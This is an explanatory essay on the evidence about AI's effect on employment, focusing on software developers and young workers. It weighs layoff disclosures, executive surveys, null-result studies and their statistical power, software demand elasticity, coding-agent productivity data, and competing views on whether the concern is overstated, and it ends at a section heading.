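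An honest employer could also leave the box blank if it cut staff to pay for AI, or because it thought AI would do their work next year, since nothing has been automated yet. The New York figure is therefore decent evidence that few large layoffs followed directly from AI taking over the work, but much weaker evidence about the other ways AI can lead to job losses.

The notices also leave out many layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that a cut of at least 25 full-time employees counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least a third of the site's employees or reaches 250 people. A company that lays off 100 of the 400 programmers at an office would generally not have to file, because that is only a quarter of the site.

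### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Expectations seem to drive many more cuts than results do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, describe a survey of executives for Harvard Business Review. Narayanan and Kapoor give the main results, based on more than 1,000 executives around the world:

| Reason for reducing headcount | Share of executives |
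|---|---|
| Large reductions in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Low or moderate reductions in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large reductions because of AI already in use | 2% |

Narayanan and Kapoor count this as evidence of AI washing, but acting on an expectation is different from making an excuse. If an executive sincerely expects AI to handle customer complaints soon and dismisses half the complaints team, those people would have kept their jobs without AI, even if the executive is wrong about what it can do.

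The survey counted executives, so it doesn't show how many jobs were cut. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the layoff data. If a fifth of companies had recently made large cuts in anticipation of AI, the national layoff rate should have risen noticeably. Perhaps the respondents came from companies unusually interested in AI, or counted vacancies they had decided not to fill as cuts.

Goldman Sachs surveyed its own bankers about their clients and got a much lower figure. Fortune (2025) reports that only 11% of those companies were cutting jobs because of AI, although the share was 31% among technology, media and communications companies. Bankers know less than executives about why a client cut jobs, but they have less reason to make the client sound forward-looking. Both surveys predate most of 2026, so they capture little of the effect of the latest coding agents, and the 2% may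 well be higher now.

Executives do not yet have much evidence to support their optimism. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80% of the companies surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced their workforce, but those reductions did not correlate with higher returns. John Graham, who directs a survey of chief financial officers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives see are still more hoped for than real.

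A company can get poor returns on AI whether it sincerely believed in the technology or used it as an excuse for layoffs, so poor returns don't show why it made the cuts. They are relevant to whether the jobs will come back. A company that dismissed people too early may have to rehire, possibly at higher pay, and it will have lost employees who knew how its systems worked. But if the tools improve quickly enough, it may never need to fill those positions again.

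## What do the studies that find no effect rule out?

Several studies have looked for an effect of AI on employment or unemployment and found none. They rule out recession-scale job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI. But some of the main studies couldn't have detected a loss as large as the working time people say AI saves them, and they could easily have missed a decline limited to coders.

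Economists call a finding of no statistically clear effect a null result. It can occur because there is no effect or because the data are too noisy to show one. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A null result is much stronger evidence against an effect of that size when the study has high power than when it has low power.

### Unemployment in exposed jobs

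The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of workers in each occupation. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs at greatest risk. They found a largely stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 14, 2026 update again found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

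Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) compared unemployment among workers with different levels of AI exposure. Unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, and this mostly held under other measures of exposure, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, EIG (2025) also checked how many workers had left the labor force a year later. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave, and the share leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. The EIG report came out in August 2025, too early to show much effect from coding agents.

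Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% whose jobs had no measurable exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. But the exposed workers earn 47% more and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so many things besides AI could widen or narrow the gap. During the pandemic, for example, unemployment rose far more among the unexposed workers, whose jobs more often have to be done in person.

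Anthropic estimates that its test could detect a change of about one percentage point in the unemployment gap. That is precise enough to rule out what it calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group would double from 3% to 6%. If the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, unemployment would reach 43% in the exposed group and 13% nationally.

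Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, used newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. An AI company has reasons to play down job losses, but McCrory was hardly repeating his employer's position, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years.

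The same Anthropic study found a possible fall in hiring. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a result that is only just statistically significant. Unemployment among young people in those occupations stayed flat, possibly because some of those who weren't hired kept an existing job, took a different one or went back to university.

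Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, grouped people by education instead of occupation, so their figures include graduates who have never had a job. They compared recent college graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. They still found no significant increase when they included people who want a job but don't officially count as unemployed, which added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate.

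This evidence is valuable because it is recent and doesn't depend on a person's last job. But it covers graduates in all subjects, so the results for nurses and teachers could hide a bad summer for computer science graduates.

### How an average can hide coders

Coders make up about 3.7% of US employment, so even a severe problem among them has little effect on national figures. In a hypothetical country of 100,000 workers, 3,700 are coders, all in the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. Unemployment among coders rises by five percentage points, and nothing changes for anyone else.

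| Group | Workers | Extra unemployed people | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 3,700 | 185 | 5.0 points |
| Most exposed quarter | 25,000 | 185 | 0.7 points |
| All workers | 100,000 | 185 | 0.2 points |

Anthropic's test would probably miss even a disastrous five-point rise in coders' unemployment rate, because the rate for the whole exposed group would rise by less than one point. The actual increase since 2023, just under two points in computer and mathematical occupations, would add less than 0.1 points to the national rate.

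Changes among beginners are even harder to see. Losing a fifth of the youngest coders, or about 1.5% of all coders, would reduce employment in this example by 55, or about 0.05%. Using real data, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, find a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They infer that AI has had only a slight effect on national unemployment so far.

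The occupational mix has the same limitation. The 500,000 coder jobs that Crane and Soto estimate are missing equal about 0.3% of US payroll jobs, so even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the overall mix would shift only slightly. SIEPR says more generally that AI could be causing pockets of disruption that are hard to see in national statistics. The stable averages are therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but they don't contradict the slowdown in coder employment or the gap among young workers.

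### Danish workplaces that encourage AI

The American null results rely on exposure scores, which don't show whether a particular employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers directly in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, customer support specialists and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

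Chatbot users earned about 4% to 9% more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage them to. But the users already earned more before ChatGPT was released. Since then, the earnings and hours of users and non-users have changed by about the same amount, and the researchers can rule out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%.

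Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison between users and non-users can't show whether AI had already pushed people out. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces that encourage chatbot use with workplaces that don't, counting employees who had since left. Total hours changed by about the same amount at both kinds of workplace, again with a margin of 2%.

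If an employer had turned all the time saved by encouraging chatbot use into job cuts, the fall would have been within that margin and too small for the study to detect. About 76% of workers had used a chatbot at work if their employer encouraged it, compared with 41% if the employer took no initiative. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, so encouragement saved a typical workplace roughly 1% of its hours (0.35 × 3%).

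The results for young workers are more precise. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and the study rules out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in that share. Denmark's total early-career share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Since 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, the largest effect consistent with the data would explain 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of that fall, or nearly a quarter. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, and their best estimate is close to zero.

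This is the strongest evidence that an employer's own use of chatbots isn't what has reduced youth employment, at least in Denmark up to 2024. A third of a percentage point is only about 4% of the Danish early-career share, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American companies adopting AI cut junior employment by about 9% relative to others. One reason for the difference may be that the American adopters had advertised for people to build AI into their operations, a bigger commitment than encouraging employees to use a chatbot.

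The Danish comparison would miss an effect that hit all employers equally, such as a general hiring freeze in anticipation of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this and suggest that such freezes, or the state of the economy, may explain the national decline. They also warn that the estimates for single occupations, including software developers, are imprecise. The data also end before coding agents arrived.

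### AI's share of working hours

AI use at work has spread quickly, but it still takes up a small part of working time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The table combines its figures with the saved-hours series from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
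|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours that involve generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 52 minutes. That is an average over all workers, counting non-users as saving nothing. Users alone save a little over two hours a week, if they work about as long as everyone else.

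The survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. This may be hard to judge, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers might overestimate the benefits. For coders, the survey could instead understate them. The highest possible answer is "more than four hours", so a developer who saves 15 hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves five. Respondents may also overlook work that an AI agent does while nobody is watching.

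### If every saved hour became a lost job

Meng and Chen (2026) use these figures in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* to test how informative the American null results are. They imagine a case, which they call full conversion, where employers use all the time AI saves to reduce employment. If AI saves 100 people 2% of their time, the employer keeps 98. If a study can't exclude even this case, its null result is weak evidence that AI has eliminated no jobs.

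In the version that matches the Budget Lab comparison, workers save 36 hours for every 100 hours they work with AI. Under full conversion, employment would fall by the equivalent of those 36 hours. The employment data are consistent with a loss of up to 39 hours per 100, so they don't exclude full conversion.

The 0.39 comes from Meng and Chen's own reconstruction of the comparison, which uses the household survey and runs from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Employment in more exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in less exposed ones, with a 95% range from roughly −5% to +8%. Meng and Chen's figures imply that people in the more exposed occupations spent about 12.8 percentage points more of their time working with AI. The calculation is approximately:

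largest loss per AI hour = largest relative fall in employment ÷ difference in AI use = 5.0 ÷ 12.8 = 0.39

Full conversion would have reduced employment in the exposed occupations by about 4.6% (0.36 × 12.8) relative to the others, which is just inside a range that extends to −5%. The household survey is noisy enough to produce such a range without AI. When Meng and Chen made the same comparison for 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the range was about −5% to +6%.

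They also reconstructed Bharat Chandar's comparison, which runs from late 2022 to early 2025. Chandar is one of the Stanford researchers behind the ADP study.

| Comparison | Largest loss consistent with the data, per 100 AI hours | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 39 hours | 36 hours |
| Budget Lab, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | 38 hours | 36 hours |
| Chandar | 45 hours | 35 hours |

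The margins in the Budget Lab rows are thin. Meng and Chen's earlier calculation, which used 499 simulated samples, seemed to exclude full conversion once they removed the older trend, but that result disappeared when they used almost two million samples. We could just as reasonably say the data nearly exclude full conversion.

The data rule out much larger losses, provided Meng and Chen's assumptions hold. If employers had cut two hours of work for each hour AI saved, employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen about 9% behind, well outside the range. Executives may be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, but across the exposed occupations as a whole, the cuts can't have exceeded the savings workers report by that much. If employers had cut only half an hour for each hour saved, the gap would be about 2%, which this comparison has little chance of detecting.

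A third test uses larger government surveys of employers to compare growth across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Within broad groups of occupations, growth was about 0.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, which is not clearly different from zero. The margin of error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller for the result to rule out full conversion. Without the adjustment for broad groups, growth was 2.7% lower, a statistically clear difference. But growth was already 1.6% lower between 2016 and 2019, though that result is less clear, so the link may have little to do with AI.

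### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 0.39 depends on several assumptions that Meng and Chen couldn't check.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| AI use is proportional to an occupation's exposure score | If people use AI more evenly across occupations, the data exclude less |
| Each AI hour costs the same share of jobs in every occupation | Large losses in one occupation could hide behind small losses elsewhere |
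| Each AI hour saves the same time in every occupation | If exposed workers save more per hour, full conversion would be easier to detect |
| No other trend affects exposed jobs differently | Rising demand for exposed workers could hide a loss, and falling demand could imitate one |
| Displaced workers don't move into the comparison occupations | If they do, the measured gap overstates the loss |
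| The mix of occupations within each group stays the same | Shifts within a group could look like an effect of AI |
| The survey of AI use covers the same kinds of workers as the employment data | The two figures would describe different people, with an unknown effect |

The first assumption looks the weakest. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI use rises with exposure only about 0.23 times as steeply as it would if the two were proportional. If that also held for detailed occupations, the largest loss consistent with the data would be about 0.39 ÷ 0.23 = 1.7 hours for each hour of AI use, several times the time saved. Meng and Chen caution that broad groups can't settle this, because AI use may vary a lot within them. The estimate is also imprecise. Still, it suggests that the null results could rule out much less than the close match between 0.39 and 0.36 implies.

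Meng and Chen also chose their method after seeing the employment results, as they acknowledge. That makes the exact figures less reliable, particularly when a difference of a few hundredths determines whether the data exclude full conversion.

For the Danish study, Meng and Chen calculate that if all the job losses fell on young workers, they could equal at most about 35% of the extra time saved at workplaces that encourage AI. Danish employers therefore don't seem to have turned all the time saved into fewer jobs for beginners, but this assumes that the extra AI users save as much time as the average user.

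### Why a loss of this size may not have happened

If a study can't rule out a job loss, that isn't evidence that the loss happened. In both of Meng and Chen's reconstructed comparisons, the best estimate is that employment grew slightly more in the exposed occupations. The data are about as consistent with a gain of several percent as with full conversion.

We also have good reason to expect employers to turn only part of the saved time into job cuts. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users who saved time said they spent some of it on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. Even where employers had taken no initiative on AI, about 8% of users had entirely new tasks because of it, such as checking its output. If those tasks are worth paying for, an employer can save hours on one task and still need the same number of people.

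Workers' reported time savings amount to 2.2% of working hours. If employers turned all of that into job cuts, the United States would lose about 3.5 million of its 159 million payroll jobs, far below the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei warned about. Losses could exceed the reported savings if companies cut jobs in anticipation of future savings or if AI agents do work that employees don't count as time saved.

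Better data would make future null results more informative. Meng and Chen recommend that surveys report AI hours for detailed occupations, so that researchers no longer have to infer them from exposure scores. Greater use of AI would also make any effect on jobs easier to detect. If AI hours doubled, each hour saved as much time as it does now, and all the saved time turned into lower employment, employment in exposed occupations would end up about 9% behind. Even the noisy household survey should detect a gap that large.

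## Does cheaper code mean fewer developers or more?

Cheaper code leads to more developer jobs only if purchases of software grow faster than each developer's output. Economists don't have a reliable estimate of how much those purchases respond to price. AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, which limits its effect on jobs in either direction.

### How demand determines the number of developers

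The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases of something rise when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity for software is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 0.5%, and if it is 1.5, by about 1.5%.

Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by a factor A, and competition forces companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/A of its old level, so purchases grow by a factor of A^elasticity. Each developer now produces A times as much, so the number of developers changes by a factor of:

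A^elasticity ÷ A = A^(elasticity − 1)

The next table shows the result if AI raises output per developer by 30% (A = 1.3).

| Elasticity | Software bought | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | No change |
| 1.5 | +48% | +14% |

The formula assumes that developers' pay is the only cost of software. If pay is half the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, the same 30% gain cuts the price by 12% instead of 23%. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then grow by 20%, and companies need about 8% fewer developers. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.1 for the number of developers to grow. This threshold rises further if companies keep some of the saving as profit or spend it on AI subscriptions.

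A more important assumption is that AI helps developers but can't replace them. Crane and Soto treat coding assistants as tools that let a coder finish tasks faster. If AI can do a developer's whole job, a company can produce more software without hiring anyone.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which companies can fill positions with either people or AI workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula predicts more jobs. With an elasticity of 4, it rose by only 0.7 points, because companies grew enough to take on AI and keep their staff. AI did about a third of the work in both cases. The simulation doesn't model the software industry specifically, so these numbers aren't a forecast for developers, but they show that an elasticity slightly above one may not protect jobs once AI can fill them.

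### How elastic is the demand for software?

Narayanan and Kapoor say demand for software is highly price elastic but don't give a number. They contrast software with food. People eat a fairly fixed number of calories, so farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs, whereas the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold. That growth is good evidence that people keep finding uses for software, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from lower prices.

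In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the economist James Bessen puts growth in US software output at about 9.3% a year after inflation. Output per developer grew 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. Dividing 9.3 by 6.0 suggests an elasticity of about 1.5.

That calculation attributes all the growth in demand to falling prices, but companies would have bought more software anyway as the economy grew and more business moved online. If purchases would have grown 5% a year at constant prices, the same figures imply an elasticity of only about 0.7. Growth of about 3% a year at constant prices, which is plausible, would put the elasticity at the break-even value of one.

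The number of developers can grow even when AI reduces the number needed for a given amount of work. Bessen counted 2.5 million developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. This growth and the recovery in developer job postings are evidence against a collapse in demand, but both might have been stronger without AI.

Elasticity can also change over time. Bessen describes how machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make cloth in the 19th century, yet textile employment kept growing because cheaper cloth sold so well. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts added few sales and employment fell. Bessen sees no sign that software has reached this point. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), however, leaves open whether demand will outgrow the fall in costs.

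Some of the new demand may come from companies that never employed a developer before. *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026) gives one example. Collie's company sells data and AI services, so it isn't typical, but small companies like it could add a lot of demand if many of them start commissioning their own software.

### How much faster would instant coding make a developer?

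Even if AI could write code instantly, developers would still spend time on meetings, design and reviews. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, surveyed Microsoft developers and reviewed earlier research. Narayanan and Kapoor quote its finding that coding takes 9% to 61% of developers' time, depending on the study.

If coding takes a share s of the time and AI reduces that to zero, the rest of the work still takes 1 − s:

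speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

The speed-up ranges from 1.1 times if coding takes 9% of developers' time to 2.6 times if it takes 61%. Estimates of coding time vary this much largely because researchers define coding differently. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), active coding takes up about 11% to 16% of the week in studies with detailed lists of activities, but more than 60% under a broad definition that includes debugging and restructuring old code.

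In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024. The developers reported spending about 11% of their week coding, 12% in meetings and other communication, 9% debugging, 6% designing systems and 5% reviewing code. The survey covered only one company, and only 8% of the developers invited completed it.

The table combines these shares with the elasticity formula.

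| Work that AI makes instant | Speed-up | Developers needed, elasticity 0.5 | Developers needed, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, lowest estimate (9%) | 1.1 | −5% | +5% |
| Coding, debugging, design and review at Microsoft (31%) | 1.4 | −17% | +20% |
| Coding, highest estimate (61%) | 2.6 | −38% | +60% |

Bottlenecks such as slow reviews and meetings limit job gains as well as losses, though people often cite them as a reason developers' jobs are safe. If demand is elastic, they keep software from getting cheap enough to create many new jobs.

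The formula also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. AI can add to that work, because someone has to tell the agent what to build and check the result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing a specification takes 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. Suppose a feature used to take ten hours, half of them coding. Instant coding would cut the total to five hours, but an extra hour each for specification and checking would raise it to seven. The developer would be about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. If AI also helps with specification and checking, the speed-up could exceed the formula's limit.

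### Much more code, slightly more finished software

The best evidence on these bottlenecks comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete; "sync" agents, such as Claude Code, that work while the developer supervises; and "async" agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, that work alone and return the result for review.

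The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who hadn't, and compared how their output changed. They used the non-adopter's output from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters may now be using AI privately. The next table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Sync agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
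| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

With sync agents, developers therefore produced more than eight times as much code but only 20% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the eightfold increase with a 30% increase in releases, but the 30% is the combined effect of all the tools, which raised lines of code about seventeenfold. The 30% also counts no releases for async agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding async agents from both combined figures gives about 11 times as much code and 30% more releases.

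Developers often adopt new tools when they are about to get busy, which could exaggerate the tools' effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. The much larger increase with sync agents is therefore hard to attribute to timing alone, but the evidence for the 20% rise in releases is weaker. That rise comes from the minority of developers who had published releases before, and it was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of the other two products.

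The bottleneck may also be smaller than the gap between code and releases suggests, because coding agents tend to write longer code than people do and a release can contain more new features than it used to. The study covers public projects, so it doesn't show what happened to software that companies build for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the autocomplete results. In the model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and extra code is of limited use without more effort to match. If G is the factor by which output grows at one stage, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

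[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily extra code can replace human effort and is unrelated to the price elasticity of demand. Autocomplete increased lines of code 3.28 times. From that increase, the model predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the actual 1.51. In the model, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

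When applied to sync agents, the same model underestimated the increases in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. Unlike autocomplete, these agents seem to help directly with later stages, so the bottleneck is moving.

More releases don't necessarily mean more demand, either. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any app store where researchers could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

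This is a warning against assuming that people will want all the software that AI makes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many manual processes they could automate. The distinction is reasonable, and most of any new demand for developers would probably come from business software.

### Can AI decide what to build and answer for the result?

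Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, designing and coding it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. They argue that AI has sped up design and coding but left the other two parts largely unchanged, because both depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers.

They expect this to last even as AI improves. Once every company can hand a decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives any company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that law and social norms can keep people accountable for delivery even if AI becomes technically able to do it alone. The engineer would then supervise the AI, much as a crane operator supervises the machine that does the lifting.

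Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* offers radiology as a precedent. Ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for reports. An aging population has also increased demand for scans, so the case doesn't show that these other tasks alone would have protected radiologists' jobs.

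Evidence from software supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how much supervision agents have needed. They cite SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits, and developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code. These developers volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical.

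But agents already do some of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor assign to delivery. The async agents in Demirer and colleagues' study planned changes, ran tests and submitted pull requests, though a person still had to review them. These agents raised the number of pull requests by 72% from developers' previous level. The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, and the effect of Claude Code rose sharply when a better model came out in November 2025. The study's results could therefore understate what agents can do now that the best models often complete a day's work or more.

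Practitioners disagree about whether code review is still a bottleneck. The posts collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) include one titled "AI Is Writing Our Code Faster Than We Can Verify It" and another announcing that Claude Code had solved the problem. These opinions suggest but don't prove that Narayanan and Kapoor are too confident in treating delivery as largely unchanged.

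Their argument about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A bank may want a named engineer to answer for its payment system however good the agents become. But accountability doesn't determine how many engineers the bank needs. One engineer might answer for software that ten people used to write, just as one crane operator does work that once took many laborers. This is a large A in the elasticity formula, and total employment again depends on demand.

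### Will people who aren't developers write the extra software?

Even if demand for software rises sharply, people other than developers may write it. People who argue that cheaper code will create more developer jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource, such as coal, when they can use it more efficiently. Jayatillake, in *Jevons Inversion*, objects that this assumes the same people do the work. If a lawyer can build a contract-checking tool with an AI agent, the amount of software grows but the number of developers may not.

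Software written by people in other occupations could have a large effect on developer jobs. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5 and a 30% gain in output per developer, software purchases grow by 48% and developer jobs by 14% if developers write all of it. If people in other occupations write about an eighth of the software, the gain in jobs disappears. If they write a fifth, companies need 9% fewer developers than before.

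That calculation holds only if the lawyer's tool replaces one a developer would have written. Many such tools are small conveniences that nobody would have paid a developer to make, so they don't take work from developers. Some may create work if a company later needs an engineer to secure or maintain them. Schmidt (2026) summarizes a view that the real danger is companies ending up with more software than they can safely run.

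Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much software work will shift to non-developers. They distinguish vibe coding, in which a user tells an agent what to do and doesn't check the code, from engineering with agents, in which a skilled person stays in control. In the SWE-chat data, vibe-coded commits introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people also hoped the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would let non-developers write software, and that each time the barrier turned out to be judgment rather than learning the language.

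The history is less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since many business analysts who aren't engineers write SQL every day. Earlier languages also required people to write precise instructions, while an agent can ask what the user wants and test its own work. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about payment systems and medical records, where mistakes can do serious harm. Their case is weaker for internal reports and simple websites, work that also gives beginners some of their first jobs.

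### Why juniors can lose while total demand grows

Total developer employment can rise while junior employment falls if AI mainly replaces the work that juniors do. Suppose each piece of software takes six hours of deciding and checking by experienced developers and four hours of coding by juniors, at the same hourly pay. If AI halves the coding time, the cost falls by a fifth. If prices fall by the same proportion and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, purchases rise by about 40%. Experienced developers' hours then rise by about 40% and juniors' hours fall by about 30%, so total hours rise by about 12%.

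| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of software | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Experienced developers' hours | 600 | 840 | +40% |
| Juniors' hours | 400 | 280 | −30% |
| All hours | 1,000 | 1,120 | +12% |

Demand in this example is elastic enough to create jobs overall, but juniors lose almost a third of their work. Their hours would hold steady only if purchases doubled, which would take an elasticity of about 3.1. Real companies don't divide the work so neatly, but the example fits the recent pattern among US developers. Their total number has grown, while Stanford researchers found that the number aged 22 to 25 fell by about a fifth. Juniors will lose less work if they can use agents to take on some of the deciding and checking.

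Even if the profession grows, some experienced developers could lose their jobs to people with different skills. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, thinks total employment may rise but points out that someone who writes excellent code may be poor at giving an AI precise instructions and auditing what it produces.

Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. A company can cut junior hiring within months, but the products that would create new jobs may take years. Someone who graduates in the meantime could struggle to find a first job even if cheaper code eventually leads to more developers.

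## Why do some call the concern overstated and others underrated?

People who think the fear of AI job losses is overstated mostly point to how few jobs have been lost since 2022, while those who think it is underrated point to how quickly the tools are improving. Many in the second group expect serious losses within about five years. The two views often concern different years and different workers, so they conflict less than they seem to. They mainly disagree about how soon better AI will lead employers to need fewer people.

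### A job-killer that hasn't killed jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the fullest case that the fear is overstated. In a September 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, he argues that AI still has not reduced employment. The share of prime-age Americans who have a job is near its record high, and software developers have grown as a share of all workers. Smith also doubts that a boom elsewhere is masking AI's harm to jobs, because the other recent shocks, such as tariffs and the Iran war, should have led to job losses too.

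Smith's explanation starts from work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation takes over some tasks, which reduces demand for workers. It can also increase that demand by making production cheaper and by creating new tasks. His example is software engineers, who write less code but spend more time deciding what an agent should write, checking the result and fitting it into products. Engineers did plenty of deciding and checking before AI, though, so some of these tasks aren't new but now take up more of their time.

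Smith also cites a Census Bureau survey of companies. Among those using AI, 44% said it enhanced work an employee already did, 10% that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Most companies reported no change in employment, and the rest were more likely to report an increase than a decrease. The survey counts companies, not jobs, as Smith acknowledges, so a shop that hires one person because of AI would cancel out a bank that cuts a thousand.

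Few occupations show signs of being replaced. The United States has about as many translators as it did in 2022, even though translation seems well suited to language models. Travel agents lost many jobs to the internet, but plenty remain, probably because their work combines many tasks. However, headcounts can miss other kinds of damage, because a translator who now corrects machine output for half the pay is still counted as a translator.

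Smith thinks workers misjudge the danger because "people don't actually know how they produce value at their jobs". He relies on a 2026 paper by Hartley and colleagues, who found that workers in AI-exposed jobs were more afraid of losing them but found no link between exposure and actual job loss.

All this is good evidence about people who already have jobs, but much weaker evidence about people trying to get one. The prime-age employment rate covers ages 25 to 54, so it leaves out most of the young workers whose employment has fallen in the Stanford data. Counts of job losses also miss graduates who were never hired. In an earlier post, Smith argued that the story about AI killing jobs for new graduates "probably wasn't real". That was defensible when the only evidence was a dip that began before ChatGPT, but it is harder to defend now that the gap has kept widening.

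### Organizations change slowly

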